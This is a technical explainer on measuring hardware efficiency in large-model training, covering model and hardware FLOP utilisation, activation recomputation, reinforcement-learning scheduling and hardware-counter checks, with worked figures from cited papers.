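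The achievable peak is more useful for judging how much a run could gain from better software. An MFU of 40% against the specified peak is 45% of the achievable rate on an A100 but 61% on the AMD chip, so the AMD run has less room to improve. For published comparisons, the specified dense peak is the better denominator because it is fixed and anyone can look it up. A software update can raise the achievable peak, which would lower an MFU calculated from it even if training were no slower.

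### Which hours to count

MFU also depends on the period over which a team averages throughput. Performance tests usually cover a few steps of steady operation. *Democratizing AI* ran ten batches and averaged the last eight, while Hu took the median of steps 40 to 100. Leaving out the first steps is reasonable in a test, because the software is still compiling programs and reserving memory during them.

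A long run also has slow periods that a short test misses. An average over all executed steps includes the slow steps after each restart, which is why the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady operation but 18% for all executed steps. This average still excludes the time between steps when the run is stopped, and it counts in full the steps that the chips later have to repeat.

Repeated steps arise because a run can resume only from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's data. If a machine fails, everything since that checkpoint is lost. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that count towards the final model, excludes both these lost steps and the stoppages. Multiplying it by MFU gives the utilisation of the whole calendar run:

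utilisation over the whole run = MFU × effective training time.

Suppose the 60-chip run from the earlier example, with an MFU of 45%, saves a checkpoint every two hours and fails once a day. Each failure loses an hour of work on average, and restarting takes half an hour. The run spends 22.5 of every 24 hours on steps it keeps, so effective training time is 93.75%.

| Period and work counted | Utilisation |
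|---|---|
| Executed steps only | 45.0% |
| All 24 hours, with lost steps counted as work | 44.1% |
| All 24 hours, with only the steps that count | 42.2% |

Training on a trillion tokens would take 27.4 days instead of 25.7. The 42.2% in the last row can also be calculated directly, by dividing the 6 × 10²² model FLOPs needed for the trillion tokens by the 1.42 × 10²³ FLOPs that the 60 chips could perform in 27.4 days at their peak rate.

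Multiplying MFU by effective training time works only if the MFU is an average over every step that counts towards effective training time, including slow ones. A steady-state MFU would make the product too high. If a team has already divided by total elapsed time when calculating MFU, the multiplication would deduct the stoppages twice. Meta avoided this ambiguity for Llama 3 405B by publishing MFU for each training configuration and reporting effective training time separately.

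An engineer tuning the software needs the steady figure, because it reflects changes in the code and is not affected by a week of hardware failures. The whole-run figure suits anyone who knows only how many chips a developer used and for how many days.

### Reinforcement learning

The choice of which hours and chips to count matters most in reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training to improve a model's reasoning and tool use. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each training step has two parts: generating the attempts and updating the parameters.

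Generation uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. *TIDE* (2026), a paper on recovering this lost performance, explains that producing a single token requires loading all the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed limits generation speed. Attempts also differ in length, and GPUs that finish early wait for the slowest. When the same GPUs generate and train, they lose more time moving data in and out of memory each time they switch.

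Tool use adds to the waiting, because tools usually run on ordinary processors or remote services. According to *JigsawRL* (2026), GPUs can be idle for more than half of the total execution time while waiting for slow tools.

Many systems use separate groups of GPUs for generating attempts and for training. Anyone calculating MFU must then decide whether to count the time the training GPUs spend waiting for attempts, and whether to count the generating GPUs at all. Kang and colleagues report a measure they call "trainer active MFU". Despite its name, it includes the waiting time, and it excludes both the FLOPs and the peak rates of the generating GPUs.

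They tested a 27-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, four for generating and four for training. In the conventional schedule, the training GPUs waited 650 seconds for 256 attempts and their scores, then worked for 646 seconds. Sending the new parameters to the generating GPUs brought the step to about 1,314 seconds. Trainer active MFU was 24.0%, and the other figures in the table follow from it.

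| GPUs counted | Time counted | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Four training GPUs | Training work only | 49% |
| Four training GPUs | Whole step | 24% |
| All eight GPUs | Whole step | 12% |

All of these figures describe the same run at the same speed. The last row counts the generating GPUs' capacity but not the FLOPs they perform. If each token passes once through a generating GPU, at two FLOPs per parameter, and then through training, at six, including generation would raise the 12% to about 16%.

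Kang and colleagues then changed the schedule so that training on each attempt began as soon as its score arrived. Step time fell to 688 seconds and trainer active MFU rose to 45.9%, or about 23% across all eight GPUs. The gain came from less waiting rather than faster arithmetic, so a figure based only on training time would have missed it.

MFU is also difficult to compare between chips. With the conventional schedule, the same model had a trainer active MFU of 31.3% on H200s and 24.0% on the faster B200s. Training takes up more of each step on H200s, so the training GPUs spend a smaller share of the time waiting.

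In larger systems, the generating GPUs can far outnumber the training GPUs. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam used up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation. If a job used both maximums, the training GPUs would be 18% of the total, and an MFU of 20% on them would be less than 4% across all the GPUs. Reflection ran generation and training at the same time because attempts varied widely in duration. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but in roughly one of every five training steps, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours.

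Generation could not come close to the arithmetic peak even on a perfect schedule, so a low figure across all the chips does not necessarily mean poor engineering. *TIDE* therefore compares a system's performance with the best that the same workload could achieve if GPU utilisation were as high as possible.

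## Recomputation and the gap between MFU and HFU

The choice of peak rate and time window affects MFU and HFU equally, so the gap between them depends only on how much work a run repeats. HFU can equal MFU or exceed it by a third.

### Why the backward pass needs stored results

In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input X by a parameter matrix W to get an output Y. In the backward pass, the gradient for W is the transpose of X times the gradient for Y, so the chip needs X again. The time between these two uses is longest for the first layer, because the forward pass starts there and the backward pass ends there.

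Other operations also need data from the forward pass to compute their gradients. Attention needs its queries, keys and values, as well as the attention weights, which set how much each value contributes to each output.

Korthikanti and colleagues added up the values that one layer of a GPT-3-style model must store. In the table, B is the number of sequences, s their length, h the model's width and a the number of attention heads. Most stored numbers take two bytes. Dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, also needs a record of which ones it zeroed, at one byte per number.

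| Part of the layer | What it keeps | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The weights before and after dropout, and the dropout record | 5aBs² |
| Rest of attention | Inputs, queries, keys, values and a dropout record | 11Bsh |
| Feed-forward part | Inputs to both matrices and to the function between them, and a dropout record | 19Bsh |
| Two normalisation steps | Their inputs | 4Bsh |
| Whole layer | | Bsh(34 + 5as/h) |

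For GPT-3, with 96 heads and 2,048-token sequences, 5as/h is 80. The activations for a single sequence take 2.9 gigabytes per layer and 275 gigabytes across all 96 layers. The model's parameters take 350 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, regardless of how many sequences the chips process at once.

### What full and selective recomputation discard

Full recomputation stores only the input to each layer, which takes 2Bsh bytes per layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chip runs that layer's forward pass again from the stored input, uses the results and discards them. GPT-3 would need 4.8 gigabytes per sequence for these inputs, plus 2.9 gigabytes for whichever layer the chip is working on.

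Selective recomputation, which Korthikanti and colleagues proposed in 2022, discards only the attention weights and the other data in the first row of the table. These make up 70% of GPT-3's activations but take few operations to recalculate.

The same paper introduced sequence parallelism to save more memory. When chips share a layer through tensor parallelism, each one still does all of the normalisation and some of the dropout, and stores an identical copy of the data. Sequence parallelism gives each chip a different part of the sequence for these operations. It doesn't increase the amount of data the chips exchange, because each exchange in tensor parallelism already has two steps, and the chips now do these operations between the two.

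The next table applies the paper's formulas to GPT-3, with eight chips sharing each layer. It gives the activation memory on a chip in the first pipeline stage, which needs the most. In the paper's tests, the 96 layers were divided into eight stages of 12. The first stage must hold activations for eight sequences at once, which takes as much memory as all 96 layers need for one sequence.

| Method | Activation memory per chip |
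|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, everything stored | 55.6 GB |
| Tensor and sequence parallelism | 34.4 GB |
| Tensor parallelism with selective recomputation | 31.4 GB |
| All three | 10.3 GB |
| Tensor parallelism with full recomputation | 4.8 GB |

The pipeline schedule in the tests added another 29% to these figures. Each A100 had 80 gigabytes to hold all its activations, parameters, gradients and optimiser data. Korthikanti and colleagues found that none of their four models would fit in memory without either full recomputation or both new techniques.

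### The ratio of hardware to model FLOPs

The backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, so a training step costs three forward passes. Full recomputation adds a fourth:

hardware FLOPs ÷ model FLOPs = 4/3.

This is a slight overestimate, because the chips recompute the transformer layers but not the output layer. For GPT-3 the exact ratio is 1.332. The difference is larger in small models with large vocabularies. In the half-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues examined, the output layer takes 14.1% of the FLOPs, so full recomputation would give a ratio of 1.29.

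Selective recomputation repeats two matrix multiplications per layer, one to compare queries with keys and one to add up the values. Each takes 2Bs²h FLOPs. Korthikanti and colleagues give the resulting ratio as

hardware FLOPs ÷ model FLOPs ≈ 1 + s/6h,

which adds 2.7% for GPT-3. But their formula does not match the operations they list. In the count of model FLOPs, s/6h is the share for these two multiplications in the forward and backward passes combined, and selective recomputation repeats only the forward part. Dividing the 4BLs²h extra FLOPs by 72BLsh², the main term of the model FLOPs, gives

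hardware FLOPs ÷ model FLOPs ≈ 1 + s/18h.

The true addition for GPT-3 is therefore about 0.9%. The paper's HFU figures are slightly too high because they use the larger ratio, but its MFU figures are unaffected.

### The 2022 experiments

Korthikanti and colleagues first timed a single layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, small enough to run without recomputation for comparison.

| Method | Forward (ms) | Backward (ms) | Total (ms) | Change |
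|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stored | 7.7 | 11.9 | 19.6 | |
| Full recomputation | 7.7 | 19.5 | 27.2 | +39% |
| Selective recomputation | 7.7 | 13.2 | 20.9 | +7% |
| Sequence parallelism alone | 7.2 | 11.8 | 19.0 | −3% |
| Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism | 7.2 | 13.1 | 20.3 | +4% |

Full recomputation added 7.6 milliseconds, almost exactly the time of a forward pass. This increased the total time by 39%, rather than the 33% expected from the FLOP count, because the backward pass took only about 1.5 times as long as the forward pass. The backward pass had twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, but the software overlapped some of its communication with computation.

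Selective recomputation also increased training time by a larger percentage than it increased FLOPs. The repeated matrix multiplications add less than 2% to this model's FLOPs, yet the layer took 7% longer. The chip also repeats the steps between the multiplications, such as dropout, which neither MFU nor HFU counts. The overhead in the last row is lower, at 4%, because sequence parallelism itself saves some time. With both techniques, the overhead for the two largest models was only 2%, compared with 36% for full recomputation.

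The team then timed complete training steps of four models on 8, 64, 280 and 512 A100s. The table compares full recomputation with selective recomputation combined with sequence parallelism. The paper gives MFU and HFU only for the combination, so the figures for full recomputation are calculated from the step times and the exact ratios.

| Parameters | Step time, full → new (s) | Gain in throughput | MFU, full → new | HFU, full → new |
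|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 1.42 → 1.10 | 29.0% | 32% → 41.5% | 43% → 43.7% |
| 175 billion | 18.13 → 13.75 | 31.8% | 39% → 51.4% | 52% → 52.8% |
| 530 billion | 49.05 → 37.83 | 29.7% | 43% → 56.0% | 58% → 57.0% |
| 1 trillion | 94.42 → 71.49 | 32.1% | 43% → 56.3% | 57% → 57.0% |

The 175-billion-parameter model has GPT-3's dimensions, so it requires the 1.08 trillion model FLOPs per token derived earlier. Each step processed 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 131,072 tokens, which takes 1.41 × 10¹⁷ model FLOPs. The 64 chips had a combined peak of 19,968 TFLOP/s. With full recomputation the step took 18.13 seconds, so the chips performed model FLOPs at 7,782 TFLOP/s, or 39.0% of the peak. When the step took 13.75 seconds, the rate was 10,261 TFLOP/s, or 51.4%.

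| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 7,230 | 9,533 |
| Model FLOPs per step | 1.41 × 10¹⁷ | 1.41 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hardware FLOPs per step | 1.88 × 10¹⁷ | 1.42 × 10¹⁷ |
| MFU | 39.0% | 51.4% |
| HFU | 51.9% | 51.9% |

The last entry uses the corrected ratio, but the published figure is 52.8%. Either way, the HFU figures do not reflect the 32% increase in training speed. With the corrected ratio, HFU stayed level or fell slightly at all four sizes, although every model trained at least 29% faster.

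These were short tests with a single copy of each model. When the team trained eight copies of the 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 chips, MFU dropped from 56.0% to 54.2%. With full recomputation, MFU was 42.1%.

A run can also recompute different amounts on different chips. Later pipeline stages have fewer sequences in progress and more free memory, so many of them can store all their activations. Korthikanti and colleagues stored all the activations for as many sequences as would fit and recomputed only for the rest. MFU rose to 52.3% for the 175-billion-parameter model and 56.4% for the 530-billion-parameter model. The gain was small because selective recomputation already added so little overhead.

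### Converting HFU to MFU

If a run repeats a fraction r of its forward pass, then

MFU = HFU ÷ (1 + r/3).

With full recomputation, r is 1 and the formula becomes MFU = 0.75 × HFU, the conversion that Google applied to older benchmark results. *GLM-130B* (2022), a paper on a Chinese and English model trained on 768 A100s, reports an HFU of 43.3% and an MFU of 32.5%. The ratio is 0.75, as expected if the chips repeated the whole forward pass. Both figures come from the same measured throughput, so their agreement with the formula does not test the conversion independently.

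The 0.75 factor is wrong for any run that recomputes less than the full forward pass. For example, multiplying the published HFU of the faster 175-billion-parameter run by 0.75 would give 39.6%, close to the MFU of the slower run.

*TPU v4* (2023), a paper on the chip that trained Google's PaLM, reports that the model sustained 57.8% of peak hardware performance over 50 days. Google reports an MFU of 46%, which is higher than the 43.4% (57.8 × 0.75) expected if the chips had repeated the whole forward pass. The two published figures are consistent if the chips repeated about three quarters of the forward pass, since 57.8 ÷ 1.25 is 46.2.

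Oumi (2025) published an open-source program for calculating MFU that includes an attempt to reproduce the PaLM figures. According to a comment in the code, PaLM's developers gave the repeated share as 75%, but matching their result required 73%, so the original figure may have been a mistake. The discrepancy more likely comes from the program, which adds the attention term for a whole training step to the repeated operations, although repeating the forward pass requires only a third of it. Lowering 75% to 73% would roughly compensate for this overcount, which also occurs in the formula for selective recomputation.

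| What the chips repeat | HFU ÷ MFU | Multiply HFU by |
|---|---|---|
| No matrix multiplications | 1 | 1 |
| Attention weights and sums only, GPT-3 | 1.009 | 0.99 |
| Three quarters of the forward pass | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| All layers, half-billion-parameter model with a large output layer | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| All layers, GPT-3 | 1.332 | 0.75 |

The ratio also limits a large model's MFU to about 75% under full recomputation, even if the chips always run at their peak rate. Readers can use this limit to spot inconsistent claims. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) reports an MFU of 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained in 16-bit arithmetic on a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The software can recompute whole layers, but this run cannot have recomputed all of them unless the card ran faster than its specified peak.

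### What current runs recompute

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 8,192-token sequences without activation recomputation. It split each layer across eight chips and the layers across 16 pipeline stages, and freed data from memory as soon as it was no longer needed. MFU and HFU are equal for such a run, apart from any recomputation inside the attention kernel.

That exception arises because programs such as FlashAttention routinely use a form of selective recomputation. They calculate attention weights in small blocks, never store the full table, and recalculate the weights in the backward pass. This method, which Schultheis and Alistarh call a famous example of recomputation, removes the 5as/h term from the memory formula, even in runs whose developers would say they recompute nothing. It repeats one matrix multiplication, which adds a sixth to the attention term's FLOPs. In Hu's 8-billion-parameter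 example, with only half of the token pairs counted, an MFU of 38.7% would correspond to an HFU of about 39.5% from this recomputation alone.

Mixture-of-experts models need more memory because all the experts must be stored and each token's data goes to several of them. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs would need 199.5 gigabytes per GPU, including 131.0 for activations, while an H100 has 80.

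Full recomputation is especially slow for mixture-of-experts models, because repeating an expert's work means sending the tokens to it again over the network. This extra communication lengthens the training step without adding to either FLOP count. NVIDIA's software therefore recomputes individual operations, which adds less than 5% to the computation, and combines this with other ways to save memory.

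| Measure | Memory saved per GPU | Repeats a matrix multiplication? |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the step that expands compressed attention data | 30.4 GB | Yes |
| Recompute normalisation | 8.2 GB | No |
| Recompute the function between an expert's matrices | 3.8 GB | No |
| Apply the router's weights before an expert's last matrix, not after | 26.3 GB | No |
| Store the inputs to linear layers in FP8 | about 16 GB | No |

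If all the savings added up, each GPU would still need about 115 gigabytes. The remainder could come from dividing the model differently, using a chip with more memory, or offloading, which copies activations to the host computer's memory and fetches them back for the backward pass. In one DeepSeek-V3 test, offloading cut memory use from 169 to 151 gigabytes and slowed training by 1.6%. Offloading moves data instead of repeating arithmetic, so it does not create a gap between MFU and HFU.

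Recomputing several of the operations in the table does not create a gap between MFU and HFU either. A run can recompute normalisation in every layer and still have equal MFU and HFU, because neither metric counts that work. Equal values therefore do not prove that a run stored all its activations.

The label "selective" now covers very different amounts of recomputation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, of which each token uses 13.2 billion. Its developers used selective recomputation throughout pre-training, but the chips recomputed most of each layer's intermediate results and stored only a small set. That set included the combined output of the experts, which is about an eighth of the size of the data it combines because each token goes to eight experts. Storing this output meant the chips did not have to send the experts' results back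 over the network a second time, though they still sent the tokens to the experts again.

In a run like this, the ratio of HFU to MFU depends on which matrix multiplications the chips repeat, so 1 + s/18h would be a poor estimate. The ratio could be much closer to 4/3. For fine-tuning on sequences of 256,000 tokens, the Motif team switched to full recomputation in every layer, because activations took too much memory even under the selective policy.

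The choice also depends on the hardware. Schultheis and Alistarh wrote their software for gaming cards with very different amounts of memory, so they let users recompute anything from the low-compute operations between matrix multiplications to entire layers.

### When each measure is more useful

MFU is the right figure for estimating how much computation a model required, as well as for comparing training speed. Estimating GLM-130B's model FLOPs from its HFU would overstate them by a third.

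HFU measures how busy the arithmetic units are. Together with MFU, it helps an engineer see how much of a slowdown comes from recomputation and how much from idle hardware, which MFU alone cannot show. In the 175-billion-parameter test, HFU was about 52% with either method, so nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer multiplications. The other 48% of the chips' capacity went unused, and removing the remaining recomputation would have recovered very little of it.

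HFU is also the natural figure to compare with measurements from the chip, because the hardware counters that Pedersen and colleagues use count repeated multiplications too.

HFU is also useful for estimating electricity use, because a repeated operation draws as much power as the original. Enskat and Wiesner found that an A100's power draw rose by about 4.5 watts for each percentage point of MFU in their single-chip tests. If the same slope applied to the repeated work, a power estimate based on MFU would miss nearly 60 watts per chip in the fully recomputed 175-billion-parameter run, where HFU was 13 points higher than MFU.

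## Checking a reported figure with hardware counters

An MFU figure is only as accurate as its FLOP count, which usually comes from a formula. GPUs contain counters that record how many clock cycles their circuits spend working. Engineers can use these counters to calculate utilisation without a formula for the model, then compare the two results.

The most direct check is to count the FLOPs with NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Compute. *Democratizing AI* reports a small experiment in which the tool's total matched the paper's formula. But NVIDIA warns that such detailed counting adds significant overhead, so engineers use it to tune individual runs, not to monitor production.

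In May 2026, Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a measure that is easier to obtain. It needs only two readings, which NVIDIA's monitoring software can collect continuously from any job. They called it Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU) in their paper and renamed it Tensor Flop Utilization in a December 2026 post. They wanted a measure that worked for every job because only about 20% of the workloads on the clusters they reviewed reported an MFU.

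### From active cycles to utilisation

The first reading is tensor activity, the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are executing instructions. The second is the clock speed. Let K be the number of FLOPs that the Tensor Cores perform per cycle at full rate, f the actual clock speed and f_max the maximum. The chip's peak rate is then K × f_max. If the Tensor Cores are active in a share a of all cycles, they perform about a × K × f FLOPs per second. Dividing this by the peak gives

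OFU = (a × K × f) / (K × f_max) = a × f / f_max.

K cancels, so the calculation does not depend on the number format or the model. If an H100's Tensor Cores are active in half of all cycles and its clock averages 1,464 MHz, which is 80% of the Tensor Cores' 1,830 MHz maximum, OFU is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. That corresponds to 396 TFLOP/s in BF16 or 791 TFLOP/s in FP8.

Tensor activity alone would overstate utilisation, because a chip under heavy load slows its clock. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a manual for the monitoring software, includes a test in which an A100 multiplied matrices at about 253 TFLOP/s with tensor activity of about 93%. The chip's peak is 312 TFLOP/s, so utilisation was 81%. A clock running at 87% of its maximum would account for the difference.

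The activity reading is an average over the collection interval, but the clock reading is taken at a single moment. Pedersen and colleagues tested how much error this causes by running matrix multiplications on a GB200 for 50 minutes. Sampling every 30 seconds instead of every second shifted the average OFU by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. The error could be larger for jobs that last only a minute or two.

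### Recomputation and padding

OFU covers every multiplication the Tensor Cores perform, including recomputation, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU. It also includes padding, which FLOP formulas leave out.

Padding arises because a GPU divides the output of a matrix multiplication into fixed-size tiles and does the same amount of arithmetic for each tile, even if part of it is empty. A 256 × 256 output fits exactly into four 128 × 128 tiles, but adding one column means six tiles are needed. As NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* points out, the GPU then performs 1.5 times as many operations, although the multiplication needs only 0.39% more. Many newer programs also group tiles into clusters and round up to a whole number of clusters.

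If a run repeats a fraction r of its forward pass and padding adds a fraction p to the operations, then

OFU ≈ MFU × (1 + r/3) × (1 + p).

With full recomputation and 3% padding, an MFU of 40% would appear as an OFU of about 55%.

Padding is usually small in the large matrices used for training. Pedersen and colleagues measured it on H100 and GB200 chips for square matrices of up to 16,384 rows. Above 4,096 rows, padding added 2–3% on average when the size was a multiple of 128, and about 5% for arbitrary sizes. The maximum in this range was about 12%, but below 512 rows padding could add more than 50%.

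Padding can add far more unnecessary FLOPs during text generation, which often processes only a few tokens at a time. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, used hardware counters to study an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generating text on an A100. With small batches, the chip performed up to 64 times as many matrix FLOPs as the model needed. Memory speed limited these runs, so the padding wasted energy without slowing them down. OFU is therefore a poor guide to useful work during generation, including the generation phase of reinforcement learning.

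### Tests on single multiplications

Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on matrix multiplications, which have a known FLOP count. For each chip and number format, they ran 500 multiplications with random dimensions for five minutes each and compared OFU with the utilisation calculated from measured throughput. They then used Nsight Compute to count the operations in each multiplication and corrected OFU for padding.

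| Chip | Format | Average error of OFU (percentage points) | After correcting for padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100 | TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200 | FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200 | FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200 | NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, and NVFP4 is NVIDIA's version of FP4. On the H100, padding accounts for almost all of the error. On the GB200, the correction barely helped except with TF32 and left OFU about one point too low, which the team attributes to the overhead of sampling the counters 10,000 times a second.

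These results confirm that the two readings accurately measure the operations the Tensor Cores perform. They can't show how well OFU matches the MFU of a training run, which also depends on recomputation, communication and a formula that may be wrong. The padding correction needs a separate profiling pass, so production monitoring has to use the uncorrected figure.

### The 608 production jobs

To test OFU on real training, the team compared it with reported MFU for 608 jobs that an internal research group ran on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025. The jobs used 8 to 5,888 GPUs. All ran on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, which supplied the FLOP counts.

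Mean MFU was 25.1% and mean OFU was 25.0%. The means were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The two figures for a job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and by more than 20 points in 6.7% of jobs.

The correlation between MFU and OFU across all 608 jobs was 0.53. The team investigated the jobs where the two measures differed most and found that 82 had faulty FLOP counts. For the remaining 526 jobs, the correlation was 0.78, although the paper's abstract gives this figure for "608 production training jobs".

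The correlation of 0.53 means that OFU accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the MFU that the software reported, which is a reason to distrust reported figures. The correlation of 0.78, which corresponds to 61% of the variation, is a better guide to how closely OFU follows a correctly calculated MFU. It is probably somewhat too high, because the team looked for faults where the two measures disagreed most, and removing those jobs was bound to raise the correlation.

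Some large disagreements also remain unexplained. Even without the 82 faulty jobs, MFU and OFU differed by more than 10 percentage points in 16.7% of cases. The next table shows the average difference for some job sizes, before any exclusions.

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Mean reported MFU | Average difference from OFU (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 |
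| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that agreement improves at large scale, and every group with at least 768 GPUs had an average difference below five points. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 64-GPU jobs agreed well and the 256-GPU jobs did not. The 608 jobs came from only 26 users and 80 configurations, so one user's settings could affect a whole group. In the 16-GPU group, the difference was close to 12 points in most jobs, which suggests a common cause that the paper does not identify.

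OFU did better at following a single model over time. During 711 hours of training on 6,144 GB200s, its correlation with MFU was 0.72 from moment to moment and 0.98 across the averages of 174 jobs. These jobs all used the same kind of model, so a counting error that inflated every MFU equally would not have lowered the correlation. The two measures also agreed to within one point on average, which makes a large error of that kind unlikely.

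### Two faulty FLOP counts

Cloud provider CoreWeave's *Measuring MFU and job performance* treats tensor activity as an upper limit on MFU, because a chip can't do useful matrix multiplications while its Tensor Cores are idle. OFU is a tighter limit because it also accounts for clock speed. If a reported MFU is well above OFU over the same period, the FLOP count or the peak rate must be wrong.

One of the 288-GPU jobs reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made it look among the most efficient on the clusters, but its OFU was 25.58%. It was training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that shrank each token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula calculated the experts' FLOPs as if they worked on all 2,048 numbers, which gave four times the actual number. The formula also left out the matrices that shrink and re-expand the vector. Overall,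 the FLOP count was about three times too high.

With the right formula, MFU was 18.45%, and OFU was still 1.39 times MFU. Full recomputation and about 4% padding would together produce that ratio, but the paper doesn't say whether the job used recomputation. Newer NVIDIA software has a formula for models of this kind. It counts the routed experts at the reduced width, adds the extra matrices, and counts the router and any shared expert at full width.

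The second fault affected an 8-billion-parameter model that combined attention, ordinary feed-forward, mixture-of-experts and Mamba layers. Like Gated DeltaNet, Mamba keeps a running summary of the text. The version of Megatron-LM in use counted every layer as if it contained both attention and an ordinary feed-forward part. Reported MFU was 24.51%, while OFU was 15.56%.

Engineers then rewrote the formula to count each type of layer separately. In later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs, the reported MFU was 17.8–18.0% and the OFU was 18.5–18.7%. This is good evidence that the new formula works, although the paper does not give a corrected figure for the original job.

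CoreWeave advises its customers to use the MFU that their training software logs, if it logs one, rather than calculate it by hand. That is reasonable for standard dense models, but both of these faults were in widely used software that had not been updated for new designs. The warning in KempnerForge's documentation applies only above 55%, so it would not have caught the first fault either.

OFU can also be higher than MFU when nothing is wrong. For a model that generates images and video, trained on 256 GB200s, the reported MFU was 26% and OFU was 34%. The run used full recomputation, which the formula left out. Adding it raised the figure to 33%, which Pedersen and colleagues present as a correction. By the standard definition, however, 26% was the right MFU and 33% is the HFU.

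### What the counters leave out

Counters do not separate useful work from repeated work. Besides recomputation and padding, they register training steps that a run repeats after a crash.

A low OFU can also have different causes, which the figure does not distinguish. According to NVIDIA's manual, a tensor activity of 20% could mean that a fifth of the chip's processing blocks are working at full rate, that all of them are working at a fifth of that rate, or that all of them are working at full rate for a fifth of the time.

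When a robotics lab was training a model on 256 H100s, OFU was lower than expected, but the team needed a detailed trace of what the software was doing to find the cause. Someone had left a PyTorch debugging option (TORCH_DISTRIBUTED_DEBUG=DETAIL) on in the shared code. Every time the GPUs exchanged data, the option triggered an extra check that ran through the machines' CPUs, which left the Tensor Cores idle for most of each training step. After the team removed the setting, OFU rose by a factor of 2.5. Training speed should have risen by about as much, since the amount of arithmetic per step had not changed.

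With more detailed counters, engineers can divide the lost time among several causes. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Chopper*, did this for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight AMD MI300X chips. They started with the time each matrix operation would take at the peak rate, then calculated how much each of four factors lengthened it:

- padding
- cycles in which the matrix units were idle
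- competition from communication running at the same time
- a clock below its maximum speed

The reduced clock was the largest factor, while padding was visible in only one operation at the smallest batch size. The method takes more effort than OFU because collecting these counters forces the chip to run operations one at a time, so the team had to measure the effect of communication in separate runs.

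### Judging a published MFU

Outside readers cannot check the counters, because only the people who run the machines have access to them. They can still test a published figure in several ways:

1. Find the counting rule. It should cover active parameters, causal attention and recomputation. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Huawei's Ascend chips, states that it counts only the token pairs that causal attention uses and only the experts that are active.
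2. Recalculate the FLOPs per token from the model's dimensions, and multiply by the throughput. He and colleagues did this for their own AI-written software instead of trusting its totals. They first checked that their formula gave the known count for another model.
3. Check the peak rate. It should be the dense peak for the number format, or an effective peak if the run mixed formats. If the report doesn't state it, divide the FLOP/s per chip by the MFU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives its peak as 2,250 TFLOP/s, the dense BF16 rate of the B300 version it used.
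4. Check which hours and chips the figure covers. A steady-state figure leaves out restarts, and a reinforcement learning figure may leave out the chips that generate attempts.
5. Compare the figure with known limits. MFU can't be much above 75% with full recomputation, and a figure above 55% on H100s deserves a second look.
6. For an unusual design, look for a counter reading. An MFU well above OFU means that the FLOP count or the peak rate is wrong, or that the two figures cover different periods. An OFU up to about 1.4 times the MFU is consistent with recomputation and ordinary padding.

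## What lowers utilisation, and how it changes with scale

A run with an MFU of 40% loses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. Part of this loss comes from recomputation, reduced clock speeds and, if the figure includes them, restarts. The other main causes are operations limited by memory bandwidth, communication between chips, idle time in pipelines, small matrices and slow chips. Several of these losses grow as a team adds chips, especially if the batch stays the same size.

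### Operations that depend on memory speed

A chip must read numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. In the time an H100 takes to read one byte, it can perform about 295 FLOPs in BF16. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times, so they can come close to the peak rate. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers takes only one FLOP for every six bytes the chip moves, because it reads four bytes for each pair and writes two for the sum. An H100's memory moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which limits this operation to 0.56 TFLOP/s, or less than 0.1% of the peak rate.

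The BERT figures that NVIDIA cites come from *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020), which timed the operations in one layer on V100 GPUs.

| Type of operation | Share of FLOPs | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation, including the calculation of attention weights | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Operations on individual numbers, such as addition and dropout | 0.03% | 13.5% |

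If everything except matrix multiplication took no time, the layer would run 1.64 times as fast. The usual remedy is fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so that the chip does not write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Ivanov and colleagues made the layer 1.30 times as fast and the whole model 1.19 times as fast by fusing operations and arranging data better in memory. The drawback is the engineering work, since they had to write a kernel for each combination of operations and each arrangement of the data.

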